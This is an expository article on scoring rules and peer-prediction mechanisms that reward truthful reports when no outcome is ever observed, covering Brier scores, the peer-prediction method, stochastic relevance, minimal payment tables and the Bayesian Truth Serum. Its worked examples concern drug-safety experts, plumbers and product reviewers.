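# Scoring rules that reward truthful predictions when the true answer is never observed

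## How forecasts are scored, and what is missing when no outcome arrives

A scoring rule is a formula that uses a probability forecast and the actual outcome to calculate a score, and often a payment. Meteorologists and economists use such rules to grade forecasters, and a well-chosen rule also gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they actually believe. Ordinary scoring rules need an outcome to compare with the forecast. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have worked on rules that do not need one. These rules set each person's payment by comparing her answers with those of other people who looked at the same thing. The best-known are the peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004), and the divergence-based version of that serum in *Incentives for Truthful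 Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014). Their intended uses include product reviews, opinion polls and networks of privately owned pollution sensors. All of them build on ordinary scoring rules.

### Scoring a forecast against an outcome

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that under existing schemes a forecaster often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather, and so ended up "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier's score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible result and what happened, counted as 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for each of the others. A perfect forecast gets 0, and complete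 confidence in the wrong result gets 2.

Brier worked through ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecasts had an average score of 0.19, where lower is better. A forecaster with no skill who said "30 per cent" every time would have averaged 0.42, and one who said "20 per cent" every time would have averaged 0.44. A forecaster who announced "no rain" with certainty every time would have been right seven times out of ten but averaged 0.60.

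Subtracting Brier's penalty from 2 makes it a reward, and this is the form that Radanovic and Faltings use. Write y for the forecast, x for the outcome that occurred, and y(x) for the probability the forecast gave to it. Then

If a forecast y gives each possible outcome z the probability y(z), and the actual outcome is x, the quadratic scoring rule gives the forecast the score R(y, x) = 2 − (1 − y(x))² − Σ_{z≠x} y(z)², which simplifies to 1 + 2y(x) − Σ_z y(z)².

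The score lies between 0 and 2. Now suppose the forecaster believes the distribution q and reports y, which may or may not be the same. Weighting the score of each outcome by the probability she gives it, she expects

1 + 2 Σ q(z)y(z) − Σ y(z)².

Adding and subtracting Σ q(z)² turns this into

1 + Σ q(z)² − Σ (y(z) − q(z))².

Her report appears only in the last term, which is a sum of squares with a minus sign in front. It costs her something unless y equals q everywhere, so the truth is her one best report. A *strictly proper scoring rule* is any payment with this property: its expected value is highest only at the forecaster's true belief. (A rule that merely lets the truth tie for first place is proper, without the "strictly".)

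A forecaster who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely expects a score of 1.58 if she reports that probability and 1.40 if she rounds it up to certainty. The difference of 0.18 is 0.3² + 0.3², the sum of the squared changes to her probabilities of rain and no rain. If her score were instead the probability she gave to whatever happened, she would expect 0.58 for the honest report and 0.70 for claiming certainty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses this "linear score" as intuitively appealing but not proper.

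The expected score lost by reporting one distribution while believing another is the *divergence* between the two, and every strictly proper rule has its own. For the quadratic rule it is the squared distance just derived:

D(q‖y) = Σ (q(z) − y(z))².

Under the logarithmic rule, which pays log y(x), a forecaster who believes q but reports y has an expected loss equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(z) log(q(z)/y(z)). This divergence changes when q and y are swapped, and it becomes infinite if the forecaster gives zero probability to an outcome she thinks possible. The squared distance is symmetric and always finite, so it is easier to build payments on.

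Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild technical conditions, every strictly convex function of the forecaster's belief generates a strictly proper rule, and every strictly proper rule arises this way. The function gives the score an honest forecaster expects when her belief is q, which here is 1 + Σ q(z)², and its graph is shaped like a bowl. Reporting y selects the plane that touches the bowl at y, and her expected score is the height of that plane at q. The plane lies below the bowl everywhere except at y, so she does best by reporting q. If she reports anything else, her expected score is lower by the gap between the bowl and the plane at q, which is the divergence. Multiplying a rule by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work reverses the sign and treats a low score as better, as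 Brier did.

### Taking the outcome away

Everything so far depends on x, the outcome. Miller and colleagues list four ways it can be missing or useless. There may be no objective fact, as with the "quality" of a product. The fact may exist but stay private, as when only the owners of a machine know how often it breaks down. It may be public, but the person being scored can influence it, like an admissions committee member who can make her own negative forecast come true by vetoing the candidate. Or it may arrive too late to motivate anyone now. Faltings (2023), in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, adds that checking the truth can cost more than the answer is worth.

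Suppose a drug is either safe or harmful, each with probability one half, and nobody will ever learn which. Several experts examine it separately, and each finds favourable, mixed or unfavourable evidence. The probabilities of these findings are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if the drug is safe, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 if it is harmful. A regulator is willing to pay to learn what each expert found, but has no way to check what they report.

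Researchers call the regulator the *centre*, meaning whoever collects the reports and pays for them, and they call the experts *respondents*. An expert's *signal* is what she privately found, and it takes one of a fixed set of values. She submits a *label*, a *prediction* or both. The label is the signal value she says she observed. The prediction is her stated probabilities for the label that a *peer* will give. A peer is another respondent whose report the centre uses to score hers. She may lie in either report. Radanovic and Faltings call the label an information report and the prediction a prediction report.

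The standard model also makes several assumptions about respondents and their signals. Respondents share a *common prior*, so they all hold the same beliefs before seeing any evidence. In this example, those beliefs are the even odds on the drug and the two lists of probabilities above. Respondents update by Bayes' rule. Given the drug's true state, one expert's signal carries no further information about another's. Every signal is possible in both states. Respondents are also risk-neutral and care only about their expected payment, which rules out an expert with shares in the manufacturer. The rules differ on whether the centre also knows the prior.

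An expert can use her own evidence to work out what a peer probably saw. Suppose hers was favourable. The probability that the drug is safe and the evidence favourable is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability that the drug is harmful and the evidence favourable is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so she now believes the drug is safe with probability 0.25/0.30 = 0.833. A peer looking at the same drug sees favourable evidence with probability 0.5 if it is safe and 0.1 if it is harmful, so the probability she gives to the peer having seen favourable evidence is 0.833 × 0.5 + 0.167 × 0.1 = 0.433. The table shows the results of this calculation for each signal.

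| Her own signal | Probability that the drug is safe | Peer saw favourable | Peer saw mixed | Peer saw unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| Favourable | 0.833 | 0.433 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Mixed | 0.600 | 0.340 | 0.260 | 0.400 |
| Unfavourable | 0.222 | 0.189 | 0.222 | 0.589 |

Each row of the last three columns gives her *posterior*, meaning her probabilities for a peer's signal after seeing her own. The three posteriors differ from one another, a condition called stochastic relevance. Without it, no comparison with peers could tell the experts apart. The differences are small, with squared distances of 0.023 between the favourable and mixed posteriors, 0.060 between mixed and unfavourable, and 0.157 between favourable and unfavourable.

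In the mixed row, the expert thinks her peer most likely saw unfavourable evidence (0.40) and least likely saw mixed evidence like her own (0.260). An expert with favourable evidence considers mixed evidence more likely for a peer (0.283), because mixed evidence is more common when the drug is safe, and favourable evidence points more strongly to a safe drug than mixed evidence does.

The table's second column gives the probability that the drug is safe, which is easy to confuse with a prediction. A prediction here is about what a peer will report. The expert with favourable evidence is 83 per cent sure that the drug is safe but only 43 per cent sure that a colleague will report favourable evidence, and both numbers are correct. Some schemes ask for the event's probability instead. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019), for example, people state how likely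 a party is to win an election, and the organiser compares their forecasts with one another before anyone knows the result. Rules of that kind need separate treatment, because the centre will see a peer's report but not whether the drug is safe.

### Honesty as an equilibrium

When pay depends on other people's reports, the best thing to report depends on what those people do. The respondents are therefore playing a game. A strategy in this game is a plan that assigns a report to every signal one might receive. A set of strategies, one for each respondent, is a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* if nobody, whatever her signal, can raise her expected payment by reporting something else while the others keep to their strategies. The equilibrium is *strict* if any other report would actually lower it. A payment rule is *strictly Bayes-Nash incentive-compatible* if honesty by everyone is a strict equilibrium.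 In symbols, write τ for the payment and h(s) for the honest report of someone with signal s. For every signal s and every report r other than h(s), the rule must satisfy

Σ Pr(t | s) τ(h(s), h(t)) > Σ Pr(t | s) τ(r, h(t)),

where both sums run over the signals t that the peer may have received.

Without the word "strict", the requirement rules out almost nothing. Miller and colleagues point out that if the centre pays nothing, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is every other way of reporting, because no report earns more than any other. The same is true if the centre pays a flat fee.

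The obvious next attempt is to replace the missing outcome with the peer's label. Each expert is then paid the quadratic score R of her prediction, where x is now the label her peer gave. If the peer is honest, that label is the peer's signal and the expert's belief about it is her posterior, so the proof from the weather case applies unchanged, and her posterior is her only best prediction. An expert with mixed evidence who reported the favourable row instead would lose 0.023 on average.

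That is a small loss on a scale from 0 to 2, and strictness matters mostly because the centre can magnify such a loss. Radanovic (2016), in *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information*, shows that if honesty beats every other report by some positive margin, the centre can multiply all payments by a number large enough for the margin to cover the cost of the work. In the drug example, an expert who never opens the file can still submit the "none yet" row, and against honest peers she earns on average only 0.030 points less than one who reads it. If reading the file takes $50 worth of her time, the centre must pay about $1,700 per point to make reading worthwhile. It can reduce the bill by subtracting a fixed amount from every payment, but then some honest experts will owe it money.

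The definition deliberately leaves a large gap. It tests honesty only against honest peers, an assumption that Radanovic states outright, and it does not rule out other equilibria. Suppose the experts all write "unfavourable" whatever they saw, and all predict with certainty that the others will do the same. Every prediction then comes true and every expert earns 2, the highest possible score, while honest experts average about 1.38. No expert gains by deviating, and the regulator learns nothing about the drug. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that uninformative equilibria like this one are close to unavoidable. If a payment rule has a finite list of permitted reports and the respondents have no signals, they are playing an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by John Nash's theorem. If respondents who do have signals ignore them and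 play that equilibrium, none of them can do better by deviating. The argument also covers reports that vary continuously, such as predictions, provided the payments do too. It does not show how much the uninformative equilibrium pays compared with honesty, which differs a good deal between rules.

A more immediate fault of the quadratic payment on predictions is that an expert's pay does not depend on her own label. She can write "unfavourable" next to a prediction that only someone with favourable evidence would make without losing any pay, so honesty is an equilibrium but not a strict one. A regulator who knew the common prior could ignore the label and look up the prediction in the table, but one who does not know it must rely on the labels. The centre also scores everyone else's predictions against these labels, so once experts grow careless with them, the incentive to predict honestly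 weakens too.

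## Peer prediction with a known prior, and why signals must be stochastically relevant

In the peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues, each expert reports only a label. The regulator, who knows the common prior, computes the posterior that someone with that signal would hold, treats it as the expert's prediction, and scores it against another expert's label. The expert's pay therefore depends on her label, which it would not if the regulator paid for predictions alone. Researchers use the term *minimal mechanism* for a rule that asks for a label but no prediction.

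### From label to payment

Suppose an expert in the drug example reports "mixed". Her implied prediction is the posterior for that signal, which is 0.340 for favourable, 0.260 for mixed and 0.400 for unfavourable. If her peer reports "unfavourable", the quadratic rule pays her 1 + 2 × 0.400 − (0.340² + 0.260² + 0.400²) = 1.457. The regulator can repeat this calculation for every pair of labels and publish the complete payment rule in advance.

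| Her label | Peer says favourable | Peer says mixed | Peer says unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1.518 | 1.218 | 1.218 |
| Mixed | 1.337 | 1.177 | 1.457 |
| Unfavourable | 0.946 | 1.013 | 1.746 |

If an expert found mixed evidence and expects her peer to be honest, she can weight each row by her own posterior. She then expects 1.343 from reporting "mixed", 1.320 from "favourable" and 1.283 from "unfavourable".

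In the middle row, an expert who reports "mixed" earns least when her peer agrees with her, because the rule rewards the accuracy of the forecast her report implies, and mixed evidence implies that her peer probably saw something else. A flat reward for agreement would encourage her to lie, since she would match her peer with probability 0.26 if she truthfully reported "mixed" and 0.40 if she reported "unfavourable". Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so if the site paid her for agreeing, she would keep quiet about her own.

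The proof that honesty is a strict equilibrium takes only a few lines. Write q_s for the posterior of someone with signal s, so that q_s(t) is the probability she gives to a peer having seen t. Someone who reports label a is paid R(q_a, t) when her peer reports t. If the peer is honest, a respondent with signal s who reports a expects

Σ q_s(t) R(q_a, t), summed over t.

This is the expected score of a forecaster who believes q_s and announces q_a. Reporting a instead of s therefore lowers the respondent's expected score by the divergence D(q_s‖q_a). Because R is strictly proper, that loss is zero only if q_a and q_s are the same distribution. So if no two signals share a posterior, every false report lowers her expected score. The argument works for any strictly proper rule. The respondent does not have to understand it, but she does have to trust that the centre calculated correctly and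 that her peers are honest.

The guarantee no longer holds if she doubts that her peers are honest. Experts who all write "unfavourable" regardless of the evidence receive 1.746 each, while honest experts average 1.385. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists such equilibria, which often give higher rewards than honesty, as one of the two main limitations of the original method. The other is that the centre must know the prior.

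### Stochastic relevance, and why no rule can do without it

The proof relied on stochastic relevance, which means that for any two different signals s and s′, q_s(t) and q_s′(t) differ for at least one signal t. Radanovic and Faltings state the same condition in terms of divergence, which must exceed some positive number for every pair of signals.

Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, proved that no payment can work without this condition, even if the centre knows the prior. Suppose two signals s and s′ give a respondent identical beliefs about what all her peers saw. They also give her identical beliefs about what honest peers will report, because those peers base their reports on their signals alone. Her payment can depend on the reports and on the prior, but not on her signal, which the centre never sees. So if U(r | s) is the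 expected payment of someone with signal s who reports r, then U(r | s) = U(r | s′) for every report r.

Now let h(s) and h(s′) be the honest reports. For honesty to be strictly best after both signals, we need

U(h(s) | s) > U(h(s′) | s) and U(h(s′) | s′) > U(h(s) | s′).

Since the signal makes no difference to U, we can replace s′ with s after each bar in the second inequality. This gives U(h(s′) | s) > U(h(s) | s), which contradicts the first. The centre can at best make the two reports pay equally, which a flat fee already does.

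This argument holds for any form of payment, and it also applies to rules that ask for predictions as well as labels. Zhang and Chen extend it to rules that question people over several rounds, because such a game can be rewritten as one in which each respondent submits a complete plan at the start.

Zhang and Chen's version of the condition compares beliefs about all the peers jointly, which matters in some unusual cases. Suppose three people each hold a red or a black card, and the dealer always deals an even number of red ones, with the four possible deals equally likely. From your card you can infer nothing about either of the other cards taken singly, but you can infer whether those two match. A rule that scores your report against only one peer's therefore can't give you a strict incentive to be honest whichever card you hold, but a rule that scores it against both peers' reports can.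 Zhang and Chen describe a generalised peer-prediction rule that scores against all the peers, and prove that it makes honesty a strict equilibrium whenever the joint condition holds. The joint condition is therefore sufficient as well as necessary when the centre knows the prior.

### When two signals cannot be separated

In the standard model, respondents draw their signals independently from the same distribution given the state. Relevance then fails for two signals exactly when their likelihood ratio is the same in every state. Here p(z) denotes the prior probability of state z, and f(s | z) denotes the probability of signal s in that state.

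One direction follows from Bayes' rule. If f(s | z) is the same multiple of f(s′ | z) in every state, that multiple cancels when the respondent updates. She therefore has the same beliefs about the state after either signal, and so the same beliefs about the signals of any number of peers.

For the other direction, let Δ(z) be the difference between the probabilities she gives to state z after s and after s′:

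Δ(z) = p(z) [f(s | z)/Pr(s) − f(s′ | z)/Pr(s′)].

If the two signals lead to the same beliefs about a peer, then Σ f(t | z) Δ(z) = 0 for every signal t, where the sum runs over the states. Take this equation for t = s and divide it by Pr(s). Then take it for t = s′, divide it by Pr(s′), and subtract. What remains is

Σ Δ(z)²/p(z) = 0.

A sum of squares with positive weights is zero only if every term is zero. So Δ(z) = 0 in every state, which means f(s | z)/f(s′ | z) always equals Pr(s)/Pr(s′). In the standard model, comparing beliefs about one peer is therefore equivalent to comparing beliefs about all of them.

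Miller and colleagues begin from the same equation but stop at the conclusion that only a coincidence could satisfy it, and that such coincidences have probability zero. That is reasonable if the probabilities arise naturally, but the person who writes the questionnaire chooses the labels and can easily make stochastic relevance fail. Suppose the regulator's form offers both "favourable" and "encouraging", and experts with favourable evidence settle on the first word 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, purely out of habit. The two words then have probabilities 0.30 and 0.20 if the drug is safe, and 0.06 and 0.04 if it is harmful. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, so an expert is 83.3 per cent sure that the drug is safe whichever word she settles on. No payment can give her a strict reason to reveal which word she had in mind.

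The regulator loses little when two signals have a constant likelihood ratio, because they are the same evidence about the state and he can merge the labels. The failure of stochastic relevance is more serious when respondents look at different things. Suppose one expert is a cardiologist who studies the drug's effect on the heart, all the others study its effect on the liver, and the two risks are unrelated. Her finding is important for the drug's safety, but it does not change what she expects the others to report. By Zhang and Chen's theorem, no comparison with their reports can then make honesty strictly best for her, so the regulator needs a second cardiologist whose report he can compare with hers.

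Conversely, a signal can be stochastically relevant even if it carries no information about the state. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give an example in which two referees grade a paper as reject, neutral or accept. "Neutral" has probability 0.2 whether the paper is good or bad. A referee's beliefs about her colleague's grade, in the order reject, neutral, accept, are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 after "reject"; 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 after "neutral"; and 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 after "accept". All three sets of beliefs differ, so peer prediction works. But a referee who never opened the paper would have the same beliefs as one whose signal was "neutral", so she can report "neutral" and expect the same pay as a colleague who read the paper and honestly found it neutral.

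### How much honesty is worth

Even when signals are stochastically relevant, the incentive to report truthfully can be weak or strong. Under the quadratic rule, an expert with favourable evidence loses 0.023 points on average if she calls it mixed and 0.157 if she calls it unfavourable. People often have something to gain from a false report, which could outweigh a small loss. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) mention a diner who would rather not praise a restaurant in case it becomes crowded.

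If the expert stands to gain one dollar by calling her favourable evidence mixed, the regulator must multiply the payments by about 44 to outweigh that gain, because 1/0.0229 is 43.7. If she gained the dollar by calling the evidence unfavourable instead, a multiplier of 6.4 would be enough. At $44 per point, an honest expert collects about $61 on average. The regulator can subtract the smallest payment in the table from every entry, which doesn't change the incentives and ensures that nobody owes him money. The average payment is then about $19, which is still a lot to pay to offset a one-dollar gain from misreporting.

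The margin is small because of how the posteriors arise. Each one is a mixture of the two lists of signal probabilities, weighted by the expert's belief that the drug is safe. The lists differ by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. So if one signal leaves her with probability P that the drug is safe and another leaves her with P′, the squared distance between her posteriors is

(0.4² + 0.1² + 0.5²)(P − P′)² = 0.42 (P − P′)².

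Halving the gap in beliefs about the drug cuts the margin to a quarter. A strong prior also shrinks the margin. If everyone starts 95 per cent sure that the drug is safe, favourable evidence raises this to 99.0 per cent and mixed evidence raises it to 96.6 per cent. The margin drops to 0.00023, and the multiplier needed to offset one dollar rises from 44 to about 4,300.

This matters on review sites that publish ratings as they come in, because each new rating brings readers' beliefs closer to certainty. Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, point out that the payments needed to offset a given gain from lying then keep rising. But the gain from lying falls, because one false review among hundreds hardly changes anyone's opinion. Which changes faster depends on the case, and Jurca and Faltings advise the site to stop collecting ratings once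 beliefs are precise enough.

Answering honestly can also compromise a respondent's privacy when the question is sensitive, such as whether they have AIDS. Payments can reveal people's reports. In the table above, for example, someone paid 1.337 must have reported "mixed" and had a peer who reported "favourable". In *Buying Private Data without Verification*, Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018) therefore score each person against an average of everyone's answers with noise deliberately added. The payments must still reward honesty despite the noise, and must compensate people for whatever privacy they still lose. This rule, too, requires the centre to know the prior distribution of the answers.

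### What the centre has to know

Under the quadratic rule, an expert's expected score falls with the squared distance between her true posterior and the one the regulator assigns to her label, so she picks the label whose assigned posterior is nearest. For the drug example, this lets us calculate how accurate the regulator's prior must be. Suppose he assumes even odds that the drug is safe, while an expert privately holds a different prior probability but agrees with him about the two lists. If she has nothing else to gain from lying, she reports every signal honestly as long as her prior is between about 0.34 and 0.63. Above that range, she reports mixed evidence as favourable, because the regulator's "favourable" row is closer to what she expects of her peers. Below it, she reports favourable evidence as mixed.

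Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. In their example, a site sorts products into nine types, from type 1, which 10 per cent of users rate highly, to type 9, which 90 per cent rate highly, and counts how many earlier products fell into each type. If raters differ in taste, the site can estimate separate probabilities for, say, fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies.

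History does not help when a respondent knows something relevant that the form does not ask about. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who has a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. The centre infers her prediction of a peer's grade from her own grade alone. She can predict the peer's grade better than that, so she may change her own grade so that the inferred prediction matches her real one. They propose asking about enough separate dimensions that no unreported information helps to predict a peer's answers, for instance by having each panellist grade the proposal from the viewpoint of each discipline.

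### The cheapest payments, and how easily they break

Scoring rules are convenient, but they do not minimize the cost of rewarding honest reports. Jurca and Faltings instead use a computer to find the payment table with the lowest expected cost that meets three conditions. Payments must be non-negative, the expected pay for honesty must exceed that for each lie by more than the reporter could gain from outside by telling that lie, and expected pay must cover the effort of reporting. Since every condition is linear in the payments, this is a linear program.

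In one example, a plumber is good with probability 0.8. A good plumber does satisfactory work 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time. If a job is priced at 1, filing a report costs the customer 0.01, falsely reporting bad work gains her 0.06, and falsely reporting good work gains her 0.02. The cheapest payments that make honest reporting worthwhile are 0.086 when two customers both report good work, 0.10 when both report bad work, and nothing when they disagree. The expected cost is 0.07 per report. Payments based on the three standard scoring rules cost between 0.17 and 0.22, and in 2,000 randomly generated settings they also cost two to three times the minimum.

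This table rewards agreement, but agreement on the rarer label earns more, which is how the table avoids the eBay problem.

Jurca and Faltings found two ways to reduce the cost further. Comparing each report with two others instead of one lowers the cost in the plumber example to 0.055, and a third comparison lowers it to 0.052. The saving shrinks from about 25 per cent with two possible labels to about 4 per cent with eight. The larger saving comes from withholding suspicious reports from publication while still paying for them, which makes lying less profitable. This lowers the cost in the plumber example to 0.02, provided no useful report has more than a 2 per cent chance of being withheld.

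Because the program minimises the budget, a customer who received bad work expects the same payoff whether she is honest or lies. Honesty gives her 0.57 × 0.10 = 0.057, and lying gives her 0.43 × 0.086 plus the outside gain of 0.02, which is also 0.057. The centre must add a tiny amount to make honesty strictly better, and any error in the assumed beliefs can then make lying the better choice.

Jurca and Faltings, in *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, show how small that error can be. They keep the same probabilities but set the gain from either lie at 0.05, and the cheapest payments become 0.083 for two good reports and 0.15 for two bad ones. A customer who thinks the chance of good quality is 0.82 instead of 0.80 then expects, after a bad experience, 0.082 from telling the truth and 0.087 from lying.

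Miller and colleagues suggest asking customers for their priors as a remedy, but Jurca and Faltings found that this can make matters worse if the customer states her prior after the purchase. The same customer can claim a prior of 0.11 and report a good experience. That combination implies nearly the same belief about the product as her true prior followed by a bad experience, so the resulting forecast is almost as accurate. It also makes the centre compute a much larger payment for two good reports. Including the outside gain, she expects 0.176, twice the 0.088 she would get for the truth. Collecting priors before the purchase prevents this, but it requires an intermediary between buyer and seller and gives every customer more to fill in.

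Their own solution is to require the table to reward honesty for every prior within a chosen distance of the centre's. The cost rises steeply with that distance. In 2,000 random settings, tolerating errors of up to 0.1 in the prior probabilities multiplied the cost by about ten. Part of the increase arises because the method keeps the program linear by imposing somewhat stricter conditions than honesty requires.

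## The Bayesian Truth Serum and its version for small groups, 2004 to 2012

The payment tables in the last section depend on a prior that the regulator must know and can easily get wrong. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum gets this information from the respondents instead. He designed it for surveys about opinions, intentions and past behaviour, where only the respondent knows the true answer. Each respondent gives a label and predicts what share of the group will choose each label. Respondents must still share a prior, but whoever runs the survey does not need to know it.

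According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), this works because the labels and predictions together imply the prior. In the drug example, an expert with favourable evidence predicts that 28.3 per cent of her colleagues will report mixed evidence, and an expert with mixed evidence predicts that 34 per cent will report favourable evidence. The probability that one expert finds favourable evidence and another finds mixed evidence is the same whichever expert we start from, so

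Pr(favourable) × 0.283 = Pr(mixed) × 0.340.

Favourable evidence must therefore be 1.2 times as common as mixed evidence, which matches the prior probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25. One honest prediction from an expert of each kind is enough to recover the whole prior distribution of signals. Prelec's rule compares the labels with the predictions directly, without this reconstruction.

### The score

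Let x̄(k) be the share of the group that reports label k, and let ȳ(k) be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that label. This means that log ȳ(k) is the average of the logarithms of the predictions. A respondent who reports label a and prediction y earns

log( x̄(a) / ȳ(a) ) + Σ x̄(k) log( y(k) / x̄(k) ),

where the sum runs over all the labels. The first term is the *information score*. It is positive if her label is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. The second term is the *prediction score*. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares and her prediction, with a minus sign in front, so it is zero if she predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise.

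The centre can give the prediction score any positive weight. With equal weights, as here, the payments always add up to zero, because the average information score is Σ x̄(k) log(x̄(k)/ȳ(k)) and the average prediction score is the negative of that sum.

In a large group, one person's reports hardly affect the averages, so we can treat her two reports separately. Her prediction receives a logarithmic score, averaged over the whole group's labels. Since the logarithmic scoring rule is strictly proper, she maximizes her expected score by reporting her posterior.

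The serum gives experts who found mixed evidence a reason to be honest even though, as the first section showed, they expect such evidence to be rarer among their colleagues than experts with favourable evidence do. The usual explanation for rewarding surprisingly common labels is therefore incomplete. In that explanation, people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so someone who holds an opinion expects it to be more common than other people do.

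Suppose a large group of experts report honestly and the drug is safe. The shares of favourable, mixed and unfavourable labels are then 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the geometric means of the predictions are 0.341, 0.263 and 0.364. The information score for a favourable label is therefore log(0.50/0.341) = 0.382. The first two rows of the table give the information score for each label in each state. An expert doesn't know the state, so she weights those rows by her belief that the drug is safe, which gives the expected scores in the last three rows.

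| | Reports favourable | Reports mixed | Reports unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug is safe | 0.382 | 0.132 | −0.598 |
| Drug is harmful | −0.837 | −0.161 | 0.323 |
| Expected after favourable evidence | 0.179 | 0.083 | −0.445 |
| Expected after mixed evidence | −0.105 | 0.014 | −0.230 |
| Expected after unfavourable evidence | −0.566 | −0.096 | 0.119 |

An expert with mixed evidence expects a score of 0.014 for an honest label, −0.105 for "favourable" and −0.230 for "unfavourable". The mixed label never scores highest, whichever state holds, but it risks much less than the other two, and she is only 60 per cent sure that the drug is safe. The honest label also has the highest expected score in the other two rows. The smallest margin is 0.096, between "favourable" and "mixed" for an expert with favourable evidence.

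### Why the honest label wins

In a large honest group, the share of label a in state z is f(a | z), the probability of that signal in that state. Compare it with the prediction q_t(a) made by a peer who observed signal t. Since signals are independent given the state, Bayes' rule gives

f(a | z) / q_t(a) = Pr(z | t, a) / Pr(z | t).

The right-hand side is the factor by which this peer's belief in the true state would rise if she also learned of a signal a. The information score for label a is the average of the logarithm of this factor over all peers. For example, an expert with unfavourable evidence puts the probability that a drug is safe at 0.222, and one favourable finding from a colleague would raise this to 0.588. If the drug is safe, this expert contributes log(0.588/0.222) to the average for the favourable label.

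Now take a respondent with signal s who considers reporting a, and fix the peer's signal t. Her own belief about the state, if she knew t, would be Pr(z | t, s). Her expected score is

Σ Pr(z | t, s) log Pr(z | t, a), summed over the states z,

minus a term that does not depend on her label. This is the expected logarithmic score of a forecaster who believes Pr(z | t, s) and announces Pr(z | t, a), so she can do no better than a = s. A false label costs her the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, averaged over the signals the peer may have seen. The loss is positive whenever the two signals lead to different beliefs about the state. In the standard model, as the previous section proved, this is the same condition as stochastic relevance.

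So although nobody observes whether the drug is safe, the serum in effect scores each expert's belief about it. Adding the prediction score makes this exact. With equal weights, most of the terms cancel, and an honest respondent with signal s earns

log Pr(z | s) − Σ f(t | z) log Pr(z | t), summed over the signals t.

An expert's total score is the logarithmic score of her belief in the true state, minus the group's average. The experts with the best-informed beliefs therefore earn the most, and the money comes from the others. An expert with mixed evidence is less sure of the state than her colleagues, so she expects to lose 0.131 in total even though she reports honestly. The centre can add a flat fee to make her willing to take part, but it must fund that fee itself.

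Honest experts earn an average information score of 0.111, which is the mutual information between one expert's signal and the state of the drug when another expert's signal is already known. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) uses this equivalence to shorten Prelec's proof, since processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries.

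Honest answers have a smaller scoring advantage when a respondent's signal gives her little new information. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), who use the serum to train language models in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, describe two such cases that Prelec identified. In one, the public already knows roughly how common each answer is, so a respondent's own answer tells her almost nothing more about that. In the other, people give the same answer for different reasons.

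The proof also depends on the common prior. To work out which labels will be surprisingly common, an expert must anticipate her colleagues' predictions, and the Bayes' rule step relies on their having the same prior as she does. Suppose instead that she starts out 50 per cent sure that the drug is safe, but knows that her colleagues started out only 20 per cent sure. She then expects them to predict too few favourable reports. If she finds mixed evidence, she lies, because she expects an information score of 0.282 for reporting "favourable" and 0.114 for reporting the truth.

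### Why the group must be large

The serum uses the share of respondents who give each label to reveal the state, and in a small group those shares are noisy. If nobody gives a label, its share is zero and the logarithm of that share is negative infinity. Prelec therefore gave a second formula for finite groups. It compares respondent i with each other respondent j in turn, leaves both out of the averages, and adds one imaginary vote for every label.

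Witkowski and Parkes show in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2012, corrected 2014) that this formula can punish honesty in a group of three. We can read their example as being about a product that is good with probability 0.7. A user has a high-quality experience with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.1 if it is bad. The probability she gives to another user having a high-quality experience is 0.764 if her own was high-quality and 0.339 if it was low-quality.

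When the formula compares her with one of the other two users, it counts only the third user's label. If that label is "high", the imaginary votes lower the share of high labels to two thirds. The third user predicted a share of 0.764, so "high" looks surprisingly rare even though the only real label counted was "high". An honest user with a high experience expects a total score of −0.450, including her prediction score. If she falsely says "low" and keeps the same prediction, she expects 0.298.

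In a very large group with the same probabilities, telling the truth has a higher expected information score than lying. Witkowski and Parkes calculate 0.191 for the truth and −0.243 for the lie, but they treat the share of high labels as certain to equal 0.764, the agent's expected value. The share will be close to 0.8 or 0.1, depending on quality. Averaging over those two cases gives 0.131 for the truth and −0.330 for the lie, so the truth still scores higher, as they concluded.

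The required group size depends on the prior. In this example, if everyone else is honest, a user with a high experience does better to report a low one when the group has fewer than six members. If the product is good with probability 0.95 instead of 0.7, honesty is the better choice only in groups of at least sixteen. A centre can't calculate this threshold without knowing the prior, but the serum was supposed to work without that knowledge.

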